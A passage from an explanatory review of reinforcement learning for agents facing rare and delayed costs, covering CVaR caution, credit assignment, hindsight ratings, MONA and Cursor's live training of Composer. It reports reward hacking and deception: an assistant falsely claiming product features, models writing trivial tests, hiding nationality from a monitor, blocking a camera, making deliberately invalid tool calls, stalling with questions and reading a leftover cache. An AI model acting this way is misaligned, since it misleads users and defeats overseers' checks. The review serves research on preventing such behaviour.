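Both cautious policies did better than the ordinary one on surfaces that training had not included. On flat ground, however, the most cautious policy earned only 1.05 points of reward per second, compared with 1.35 for the ordinary one. It was also too cautious to climb the ramp in 30% of trials. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy on each surface, but 30% of 15 isn't a whole number, so the percentages are best read as approximate.

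The robot also chose among the three policies by trying each and comparing the rewards. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled on the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes. But on the turf it rejected the policy that stayed upright most often, because that policy earned less reward per second. The robot was comparing policies by the training reward, which mostly measured how well it followed commands. A reward that undercounts falls can therefore undo the benefit of cautious training when it is used to choose between policies.

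*DiffCVaR* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a safety rule based on CVaR. In simulated navigation with more obstacles than in training, this combination succeeded in 88.2% of runs, compared with 42.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning, but its trips took nearly three times as long. A CVaR safety rule without the learned part succeeded in 40.4% of runs, so the risk measure alone doesn't explain the improvement.

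Too much caution can cause accidents. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated boat on the average return and then had it choose actions by CVaR, the average of only the worst returns. In the easiest of three settings, the boat reached its goal in 92.7% of runs when it used the average of all its estimated returns, 54.7% when it used the worst half, and 30.7% when it used the worst quarter. Almost all the failures were collisions or departures from the permitted area. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the information that CVaR discards, since two actions with similar worst cases can differ greatly in their other returns.

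The researchers' own method varies the weights during training and uses the exponential weights afterwards. It succeeded in 86.7% of runs in the hardest setting, against 73.3% for the ordinary network. With equal weights after training, it still succeeded in 82.7%, so most of the improvement came from varying the weights during training rather than from caution at deployment. The researchers have not yet tried the method on a real boat.

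### Results with language models

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained small language models on the worst fraction of their responses to each prompt. The table gives results for a model with 70 million parameters on two tasks. The first is avoiding harmful responses, with safety scored by a learned model. The second is completing film reviews positively, with the score given as a probability between 0 and 1. Higher scores are better on both tasks.

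| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| On the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| One model with adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training on the worst 10% greatly improved the worst safety scores without making other results worse. On reviews, it raised the worst scores but lowered the broader average. The review scores varied by about 0.2 to 0.26 between training runs, so small differences mean little. The adjustable model learned from many values of α and receives the chosen value as an input, like the agents in an earlier section that learned from many prices. It did about as well as separate models trained for each value. An untrained model with the desired level of risk stated in its prompt had a worst-20% safety score of only 0.98.

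These tails are not very rare, and they cover only different responses to the same prompt. Training still averages over prompts, so if one prompt in a million led to disaster every time, it would have a millionth of the influence on training, whatever the value of α. For a coding agent, the situation itself is often what is rare, such as a workspace with the only copy of a thesis, so the designer would have to apply CVaR across situations as well.

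An agent's risks also add up over a task. If each of ten steps has a 0.1% risk of disaster, the whole task has a risk of almost 1%. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) proposes a single tail-risk budget shared by all the steps in a language model agent's workflow. The method tracks how risk carries over from one step to the next and gives severe outcomes more weight than mild ones.

### Losses that the simulator cannot produce

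Each of these objectives only reweights results that occur in training. If every sandbox restores deleted files and the reward omits lost data, skipping the check gains $5 every time. The average is then $5, the CVaR is $5 for every α, the variance is zero, and the entropic objective gives $5 for every β. The adversary in the theorem of Chow and colleagues doesn't change this, because multiplying a loss's probability by 100 has no effect when that probability is zero.

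Caution can carry over to a new cause of a familiar loss. The robot on the turf had not been trained with hidden cones, but the cones made it stumble, and it had lost reward for stumbling in simulation. Similarly, a coding agent penalised for losing data in some directories might be careful in unfamiliar ones, but no choice of α would teach it to protect data if training had never penalised data loss.

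Improving the simulator can therefore matter more than the choice of risk measure. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for which training across varied physics worked only after engineers had modelled its motors better. The review also describes EPOpt, which trains on the worst cases across a set of simulators and adjusts the set as data from the real robot arrives.

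A few real runs can reveal that a simulator is missing something. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), researchers recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on a real four-legged robot. Several networks that estimate future reward disagreed so much on these recordings that the researchers held back a new policy that walked well in simulation. Such a test can detect a constant difference, like a heavier load, but ten runs have only a 1% chance of including an event that happens once in 1,000 runs.

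Designers can also try to extrapolate from near misses. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines a method that scores how close a model comes to failing on each test input, fits a line to the highest scores, and extends it to estimate the worst case in a much larger deployment. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models tested. The method can also fail badly when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, because scores on common inputs may be unrelated to scores on rare ones.

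Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model to make the forecast more accurate. In a grid world where about 0.15% of layouts contain many traps, a test set of 96 layouts usually includes none of them. Retraining cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 and the worst shortfall in return by more than two thirds. Ordinary training on the same layouts improved the forecast about as much and the worst case somewhat less. But both kinds of training used large sets that included the layouts with traps, so someone had to anticipate the traps before training.

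## How can training take account of costs that arrive late?

Suppose a coding agent clears a directory without checking it, finishes its task and passes every test. Three weeks later, a colleague looks for the survey data that was in it. Even if such losses are common and the designer knows how much harm they do, training may not account for them because they are discovered too late.

### Three ways a late cost disappears

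A training episode may end before a loss appears. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that agents built on language models typically take from 10 to more than 100 turns per episode, where a turn is one response from the model plus the environment's reply. Training adds up only the rewards within the episode, so a loss discovered three weeks later has no effect on training, however large a penalty the designer intended. Some algorithms partly make up for a short episode by adding an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, which they learn from episodes that did reach the later stages. This works for a robot whose walk is cut off after 20 seconds, but not for the month after a cleanup, because no training episode covers it.

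If the episode lasts long enough to include the loss, discounting can still shrink it, as with the deletion discovered after 100 steps in an earlier section. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, a $3,000 loss 500 steps later counts as only about $20.

The return may also include the whole loss without showing which action caused it, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. Zhang cites a set-up in which coding agents averaged about 64 turns per task. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame. If the agent skips the check on turn 3 and the loss appears on turn 64, training discourages the harmless turns in between as strongly as the mistake.

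### Longer horizons and their price

A higher discount factor γ preserves more of a late loss, but it also makes returns noisier, because they include more chance events unrelated to the action. If every step of an endless task adds independent noise of the same size, the variance of the return is proportional to 1/(1 − γ²). The table applies this to the cleanup example.

| Discount factor | A $3,000 loss 500 steps later counts as | Agent skips the check if the risk is below | Episodes needed for equal precision |
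|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $20 | 25% | 1× |
| 0.999 | $1,819 | 0.27% | 10× |
| 0.9999 | $2,854 | 0.18% | 100× |

Longer episodes take more computing time, and someone has to simulate their events. To catch the missing survey data, the sandbox would need a simulated colleague who comes back for it. Longer training examples are also not always better. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that training agents on longer stretches of example runs made them more reliable, but the gains shrank as the stretches grew, and the longest ones taught agents to keep acting when they should have stopped. Agents trained on all the short examples and then on only half of the long ones did better than agents trained on the full long runs.

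### Finding the action to blame

Blame that falls on harmless actions tends to cancel out over many episodes, because those actions are about as common in episodes that go well. An agent can therefore learn a lot from a single reward at the end of each episode. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair real software, rewarding it only for passing the project's tests, and raised its success rate on a standard benchmark from 31.3% to 47.9%. But that experiment produced many successes and many failures to compare, which training would not have if losses were rare.

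An older remedy is to move the final reward back to the steps that produced it. *RUDDER* (2018) trains a network to predict the return of the whole episode from what has happened so far, then rewards each action with the change in that prediction. Suppose the predicted return is $20 before the agent clears a directory without checking it, and the network has learned that 1% of such deletions lead to a $3,000 loss. The prediction falls by $30 to −$10, so the agent receives a reward of −$30 at once, even if nobody would notice a loss for another 500 steps. If the predictions are accurate, the redistributed rewards add up to the original return, so the best policy stays the same.

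In one of *RUDDER*'s tests, a simpler method that learned directly from the final return took about 3 times as long as *RUDDER* when the reward came 10 steps late, and about 19 times as long when it came 50 steps late. *RUDDER*'s learning time hardly changed. But the network can learn to connect a deletion with its discovery only if some training episodes contain both.

Recent methods for language models work in a similar way. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the model look back over the episode once the outcome is known, which requires an extra pass through the model. Partly to save that time, *GraphHCA* (2026) estimates the probability of success before and after each step and gives credit according to the ratio. Judging individual steps adds noise, because few attempts pass through exactly the same situation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for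 Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes credit for the step with credit for the whole episode.

Sometimes records alone can't show which action mattered. Zhang proves this with an artificial example, but the same problem can arise with the coding agent. Suppose the agent checks every valuable directory, skips every worthless one and never loses data. The recorded outcome is then the same with and without a check, whether the checks prevented every loss or were useless. To find out which, the designer can copy the sandbox just before the decision, run one copy with the check and one without, and compare the results. Zhang shows that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, provided that the copies restore everything relevant and continue under the same conditions. This requires extra runs and an environment the designer can copy.

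### Early signs of a late outcome

If waiting for the outcome takes too long, a designer can reward a surrogate, which is something measurable sooner that predicts the outcome. Surrogates are useful for recommendation services because it may take two months to find out whether a podcast suits a listener, and by then the service has made many more recommendations. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) uses early signals to learn about these long-term outcomes sooner.

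For the coding agent, the count of uninstructed deletions described earlier could serve as the surrogate. If 1 in 100 such deletions in past records later caused a $3,000 loss, training can include a $30 penalty for each one immediately.

A surrogate works only as long as the agent can't improve it without also improving the outcome. An agent charged for deletions might move unwanted files to a temporary folder that the system empties overnight. The deletion count would fall while the losses continued, and the $30 price would no longer be right because it was calculated from the old behaviour. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* that rewards for single steps can lead to reward hacking in software tasks when they conflict with the long-term goal. The designer therefore has to keep collecting some late outcomes to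 check that the surrogate still predicts them.

### Rating advice after its consequences

A person's immediate rating is also a surrogate, and a language model can influence it directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge an answer when they read it. If the answer is advice, they have to guess how following it will turn out, and the advice itself shapes their guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings rewards a model for making people too optimistic. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating:

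1. The assistant advises a user, who then makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
2. Another language model, acting as a world model, simulates what happens next, for example whether the television has the resolution the user needs.
3. The evaluator rates the conversation after seeing this outcome.
4. Training adjusts the assistant to earn higher ratings of this kind.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant and course advice. The assistant could see the price and eight features of each of three options, but the user had to ask about the features. The assistants were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, the evaluator and the world model. For each task, the simulated evaluator chose the better conversation in each of 10,000 training pairs.

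The researchers also calculated the user's true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest was $1,200 scores 0.8.

Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings with a standard algorithm reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. The model had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight ratings instead gave a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18.

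Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with the help of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service once after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement they had been given. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
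|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings are a poor training signal here because people liked both assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought (first row). The better assistant did more than talk people out of buying, which would have raised true utility only to zero. However, the assistants' replies were prepared in advance, the requirements were assigned and no one lost any money.

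The simulated consequences may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors do less harm than a user's wrong guess, because the world model isn't given the conversation, so the assistant can't use it to make the prediction more favourable. When they replaced the large world model with the assistant's own, less accurate one, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

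That result is encouraging, but the world model mostly had to predict whether a product with known features met a stated requirement, which is much easier than predicting who will need a directory next month. Random errors would largely average out over many episodes, but consistent ones would not. If the world model failed to predict nine in ten losses, a $3,000 loss would count as $300 on average, and the agent would skip the check at any risk below 1.7%. An assistant can also exploit an error that it can't influence. For example, if the world model wrongly predicted that expensive televisions always satisfy their owners, training would reward the assistant for steering users towards them.

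Simulations must also stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that ignoring everything after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards that range over $3,000, the limit is about $2,000 after 500 steps and $13 after 1,000. This formula covers only the missing future, not mistakes in the simulated part, and the discount makes the far future look less important than the deployer might consider it.

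### Approval instead of outcomes

Researchers at Google DeepMind propose nearly the opposite. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to ignore everything that happens after its next step, and have an overseer judge in advance whether that step will be useful later. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In each situation s, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

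r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Later rewards don't count at all, as if the discount factor were zero. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

MONA is designed to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. Suppose training penalises the coding agent if a scan at the end of the episode finds that a valuable file is missing. An ordinary agent could learn to replace the file with an empty one of the same name. Under MONA, the scan's result doesn't affect the reward for the step that creates the empty file, so the agent would learn the trick only if the overseer approved of it.

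Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both:

- **Programming.** Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they were too simple. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, thorough set.
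- **Loans.** The same model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the "correct" decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through a more positive or negative tone, which the monitor didn't catch. With MONA, it didn't, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.
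- **Boxes.** An agent in a small grid world earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in a second box. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

MONA earned less of the training reward in all three tasks, but little of this was a real loss, because the researchers had designed the tasks so that the extra reward came from cheating. The real loss would be missing good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first thought was a mistake. Their experiments don't measure how often MONA would miss such a strategy, but in the grid world they added errors to the overseer's judgement. When the errors were large, the agent had to look more than one step ahead to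 complete the task.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that simply returns the answers the tests expect. And approval has to come from the overseer's own judgement. When the researchers instead based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each rewritten loan application, the trained model again learned to signal nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues cite this result against hindsight feedback. They think such feedback can remedy single-step faults such as flattery but could encourage hacking over several steps. The warning is fair, but the result does not test Liang and colleagues' method. In the loan task, influencing the later decision was itself the violation, whereas a shopping assistant is supposed to influence what the user buys, and hindsight ratings go wrong mainly when the simulated outcome is wrong.

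For a late cost that people already understand, training on approval is probably better than training on outcomes. A reviewer can object to an unchecked deletion immediately, without simulating the next three weeks. Training on outcomes is more useful when nobody can tell in advance which actions will have late costs. However, it also gives the agent a reason to hide the damage or delay its discovery until after the episode, which becomes a bigger problem as agents get better at concealment. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. They also describe a compromise in which the agent optimises a fixed number of steps ahead and approval covers later effects.

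### Code that passes its tests and costs more later

In software, late costs are mainly maintenance costs. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites a classic analysis in which maintenance accounts for around 70% of the total cost of software. When a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests, its reward does not include these costs. Several recent experiments measure them by giving another agent the next task.

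Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the bodies of working functions from real projects and had agents write new ones. They kept only versions that passed the original tests, then asked the same model to solve a further problem, starting from either the agent's version or the human one. Across four models and four benchmarks, the models succeeded less often with agent code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Common measures of code complexity mostly did not explain the difference. Subtle changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors, and the original tests had evidently not covered them.

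In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on sequences of three real changes to the same project. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes, but there was no clear disadvantage when those changes had passed all the earlier tests.

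The two results conflict on whether code that passes its tests still has a hidden cost. This may be because Patel and colleagues had agents rewrite the functions that the next problem involved, while in the other experiment more than a quarter of the later tasks had no functional connection to the earlier ones. The models also differed. Both teams ran each condition only once per task, so chance may explain some of the gaps.

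Much of the problem that Pan, Zhang and colleagues found was detectable at the start. In 68% of pairs, the agent's own code already failed earlier tests, often because the agent had never completed the earlier task. A reward based on those tests would have penalised the failure immediately. In an ordinary benchmark, however, the next task starts from the developers' correct code, so the failure has no further consequences.

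Costs can also build up over a longer series of changes. In Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents extended their own programs through three to eight versions. The average cost of producing a version rose 2.2 times from first to last, and in 77% of runs complexity became more concentrated in a few large functions. Some of the extra cost may come from the programs getting larger, as no human programmers did the same tasks for comparison. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version but did not slow the decline in later ones.

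Evidence from human maintainers is less worrying. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with 151 participants, programmers who extended code written with an AI assistant were not significantly slower or worse than those who extended code written without one. However, the experiment studied people working with assistants, not agents working alone. Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines of merged code and found that code from agents under human supervision generally stayed unmodified for longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the result depended on the method of analysis. Long survival doesn't prove that code is easy to maintain, because programmers may also leave code alone when they find it hard to change.

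When an agent succeeds, the people who could remove these costs may not notice them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) put outdated lines into the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but some first ran a test command that tested nothing or searched for a folder that no longer existed. A maintainer could quickly correct the line, but may never learn that agents keep wasting steps because of it.

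Training has begun to reward code for more than passing tests. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) uses a grader to rank passing solutions on qualities such as small changes and few side effects. Agents trained this way solved more tasks later in training and used fewer turns than agents rewarded only for passing. Much like MONA's overseer, the grader judges the code immediately, so its ranking predicts maintenance costs rather than measuring them.

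A designer could train on the measured harm directly by rewarding an agent according to whether the next agent succeeds, but that signal would be very noisy. If a change lowered the next agent's chance of success from 50% to 44.4%, the average drop that Pan, Zhang and colleagues found, distinguishing the two versions of the code with reasonable confidence would take more than 600 follow-up runs from each. Training could spread those runs over many different changes, but each run would still require an agent to complete an extra task. Running every earlier test before giving the reward takes far less compute and would catch the failures behind most of that drop.

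## Can an agent learn from real consequences after deployment?

Sandboxes leave out most of what a deployer can lose, so the direct remedy is to train the agent on the results of real use. A deletion that destroys somebody's data can then lower the return. The designer no longer has to estimate how often directories hold valuable data, because the agent works in the deployer's own directories. But the agent learns from a destructive deletion only after someone has lost the data.

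Suppose 1% of directories of a certain kind hold valuable data, and the policy needs about ten losses before it changes reliably. An agent that never checks will clear about 1,000 directories before causing ten losses, which cost $30,000 at $3,000 each. Once it has learned to check, it saves $25 per directory on average, so it recovers the $30,000 after another 1,200 directories. A company with many users might reach that number in a day, but the losses would fall on ten users while all the others benefit.

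### Training on users' reactions

Cursor makes a programming tool with a built-in coding agent. (According to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, the product now goes by the name Grok Build.) The agent can run on Composer, a model that the company trains itself. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the main reinforcement learning, which takes place in simulated sessions with the same tools that users have. In March 2026, the company described a further stage that uses live sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

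1. Collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Convert the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Update the model.
4. Test the new version on a set of benchmarks, including one built from Cursor's own programming work, to make sure it hasn't become worse.
5. Release it to users and start again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. It has to be quick because the training algorithm works best on data from the version it is updating. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) explains that with older data, the importance weight, here the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, can grow exponentially with the number of updates since the data was collected. If every update made an action 2% more probable, a reward that arrived 100 updates late would need a weight of about 7, and a few such examples could dominate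 the training.

Jackson and colleagues turned to live sessions because they found the user harder to simulate than the computer. They compared versions of an earlier model, Composer 1.5, on live users. Agents' edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. The company doesn't report the number of users, the margins of error, or whether the percentages are relative. If they are, 100 dissatisfied messages became about 97, which is a modest improvement. None of the three figures measures damage.

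### How a real signal can mislead

Live training also taught Composer two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. The first was to make invalid tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call, so these failures never brought a negative reward.

A discarded example can't reinforce anything, so the habit probably grew indirectly. Each time a valid attempt failed, training made valid calls less probable on similar tasks. Some of that lost probability shifted to broken calls, which training never discouraged. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

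The second trick was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so a bad edit could lower the reward but a clarifying question could not. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor does want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. This is like setting the cost of a check, c, to zero in the cleanup example. The threshold c/D then also falls to zero, and the agent checks every directory, however safe. Cursor noticed the problem while monitoring how often the model made edits, and changed the reward. A question takes perhaps a minute of the user's attention, and a reward that counted that minute against the model would have given it a reason to stop asking.

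Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores the data. But they argue that live training also makes hacking easier to catch, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done, while in a simulation a model that cheats gets a higher score.

This argument is good for faults that users notice, such as an agent that keeps asking questions, but much weaker for hidden damage. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a coding agent empties the wrong directory, the user may keep the edit without complaining, and the colleague who later finds the survey data missing was never part of the session. A reward based entirely on real reactions can therefore still fail to penalise a real loss.

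Live training has an advantage when losses are rare, because a popular agent handles enough tasks to encounter them. If each version completed a million tasks and one in 10,000 destroyed $3,000 worth of data, there would be 100 losses to learn from by the next update, but users would have suffered $300,000 of damage. A company in that position should block the dangerous command after the first few reports rather than wait for training to discourage it.

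### Why simulation remains necessary

Another reason for realistic training is that a model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake and then behaves differently, trying tricks that earn reward there, according to Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. This is an engineer's remark without a measured rate, but it fits the evidence that Claude models excused harmful acts by deciding that they were in a simulation. In live training, the model learns in the environment where it will work, so it has no such difference to exploit.

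Cassano doesn't think live training can replace simulation, though. People stop using a bad model, and then it gets no feedback, so the model has to be good before live training can start. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, added that methods like GRPO require running the same task 16 or 128 times, which a simulator can do, but a live user makes a request only once. A failed attempt in a live session also wastes the user's time, not just processor time as in simulation.

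Cursor's later choices support this view, since the company greatly expanded its simulated practice despite having a huge supply of live sessions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Many start from real code. For example, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to write it again. The model cheated here too, once by recovering a deleted function's signature, the description of its inputs and outputs, from a leftover cache file.

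### Learning from records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on records of past operation, so the agent can learn from consequences that have already happened without acting itself. Each record contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. A network learns from these records to estimate the return of any action in any state.

The difficulty is with actions missing from the records. Suppose ten untried actions in some state are all worth $0, but the network's estimates are typically off by about $10 in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be about $15 on average, and a policy that picks the highest estimate will choose that action. An agent that could try the action would soon discover the mistake, but one that learns only from records never does. The overestimate can also spread to earlier states whose value depends on this one.

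The usual protection is pessimism. Instead of the estimate μ, the agent maximises

μ − ασ,

where σ measures how uncertain the estimate is and α sets the degree of caution. Designers often train several networks and use their disagreement as σ. With α = 1, a familiar action with an estimate of $20 and an uncertainty of $2 scores $18, and an untried action with an estimate of $35 and an uncertainty of $30 scores only $5. The agent takes the familiar action. It may thereby miss a better one, which is the price of learning without acting. Yang adds that offline training is often unstable and sensitive to its settings.

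Pessimism protects the coding agent against actions that are missing from the records, so it works well if the records come from careful programmers. They always check before deleting, so the records contain no unchecked deletions, the estimates for such deletions are uncertain, and the agent keeps checking. But pessimism doesn't protect against missing costs. If the records came from careless agents whose losses nobody wrote down, they would contain thousands of unchecked deletions, all apparently successful. The networks would give similar, favourable estimates for skipping the check, so σ would be small and pessimism would change nothing.

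### Cooling a building while people are in it

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned while controlling real equipment. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, ran it on the chilled-water plants at two sites, one serving several university buildings and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use, so the main cost in training was one the owner actually paid.

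The team had no accurate simulator. It had several months of records from the existing controller, which followed fixed rules and rarely varied its settings. Networks trained on these records predicted energy use well from the weather and the demand for cooling, often without using the settings at all. Such a network is useless for choosing settings, despite its low error. To detect the problem, the researchers altered one setting, such as the temperature of the chilled water, and checked whether the predictions changed as engineers would expect. They also came to prefer training data from the agent's own varied decisions.

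Those data accumulated slowly, at about 300 examples a day, and the building managers expected the agent to match the old controller within a few weeks. The agent retrained every day and chose new settings every five minutes:

1. Generate about 100,000 combinations of settings that respect all 59 limits on what the agent may do.
2. Have several networks predict the energy use of each combination, and the sensor readings that are subject to a further 24 limits. Let μ be the average prediction and σ the disagreement.
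3. For an upper limit u on a reading, discard every combination for which μ + ασ is above u.
4. From the rest, normally choose the combination with the lowest μ + ασ for energy. With a small set probability, explore instead, favouring combinations with a low μ − ασ.

Because of the signs in the last two steps, the agent risks a higher electricity bill while exploring but does not knowingly put the equipment or the occupants at risk. Uncertainty about a limit always counts against an action, whereas uncertainty about energy use counts in its favour when the agent is exploring, because an uncertain combination may turn out to be unusually efficient.

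The researchers had considered penalising each violation, since small ones were acceptable, but found it very hard to get anyone to specify the penalties. Building managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable but struggled to write down all the rules in advance, and some rules contradicted each other and left no permitted action. The limits on sensor readings also hold only as far as the networks' predictions are right. Two safeguards didn't depend on perfect predictions. The building's own management system checked each action and could change it, and, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), control went back to the old rules whenever the agent could find no safe action.

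In three-month trials, the agent used 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other. The two controllers took alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand, so a mild week would not explain the savings. They had also tuned the old controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. The agent kept readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. But both trials ran in the milder months between seasons, and the agent saved less when the weather was hot and the plant was close to full capacity. According to the survey, the trials were also two experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

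*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, smaller trial of two controllers on a home heat pump. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, reinforcement learning used 20.9% less energy (95% interval 2.6% to 38.3%). Model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model that engineers build for the house, used 18.1% less (4.4% to 30.9%). The intervals overlap almost completely, so the trial can't show which saves more energy. The researchers estimate that reinforcement learning would take about a third less engineering work in a new house, but starting it safely remains difficult.

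Practising in a simulator first can help an agent at the start of deployment. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes an agent that Silvestri and colleagues trained in a simple model calibrated with measurements from a building. They then ran the agent in that building for two months. It improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller and used no more energy.

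Cooling suits this kind of learning unusually well. A meter measures the main cost every few minutes, the person who pays for the exploration also gets the savings, and a room that is slightly too warm will be comfortable again within the hour. An unchecked deletion has none of these advantages. Even with cooling, Luo and colleagues left out one decision, the order in which the chillers switch on, because its effects take weeks to appear.

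### Practice in a learned world

Developers can also use records to train a simulator, called a world model, instead of a policy. The model that predicted shoppers' outcomes in the previous section is an example. An agent can practise in a world model without affecting anything real, and Yang proposes this approach whenever real actions are expensive. The agent would do most of its training inside the model and act in reality only occasionally, to collect data and test itself. The new data would then improve both the agent and the model. Yang also wants world models to predict the cost of an action, such as its running time, so that an agent could try less costly options first.

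This is a proposal rather than a result. It also shares the weakness of the records, because the world model has no basis for predicting data loss if the records leave it out. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of ways to replace real experience, warns that a confidently wrong substitute can be worse than none.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the general approach in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* with a system called DreamGym, in which a language model simulates the environment. The model takes as input the task, the agent's actions so far and a few similar examples from past records. It generates reasoning about what the latest action would do, then outputs the next state and the reward. The system also creates harder versions of tasks that the agent completes only some of the time, since the agent learns most from those. The agent can then train briefly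 in the actual environment.

The table shows success rates for an agent with 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks: shopping on a website, doing chores in a simulated home, and using realistic copies of websites. The training algorithm is GRPO in every column. A step is one action and its result.

| Benchmark | 80,000 steps in the actual environment | Synthetic practice only | Synthetic practice, then 5,000 actual steps |
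|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| ALFWorld (chores) | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
| WebArena (websites) | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |

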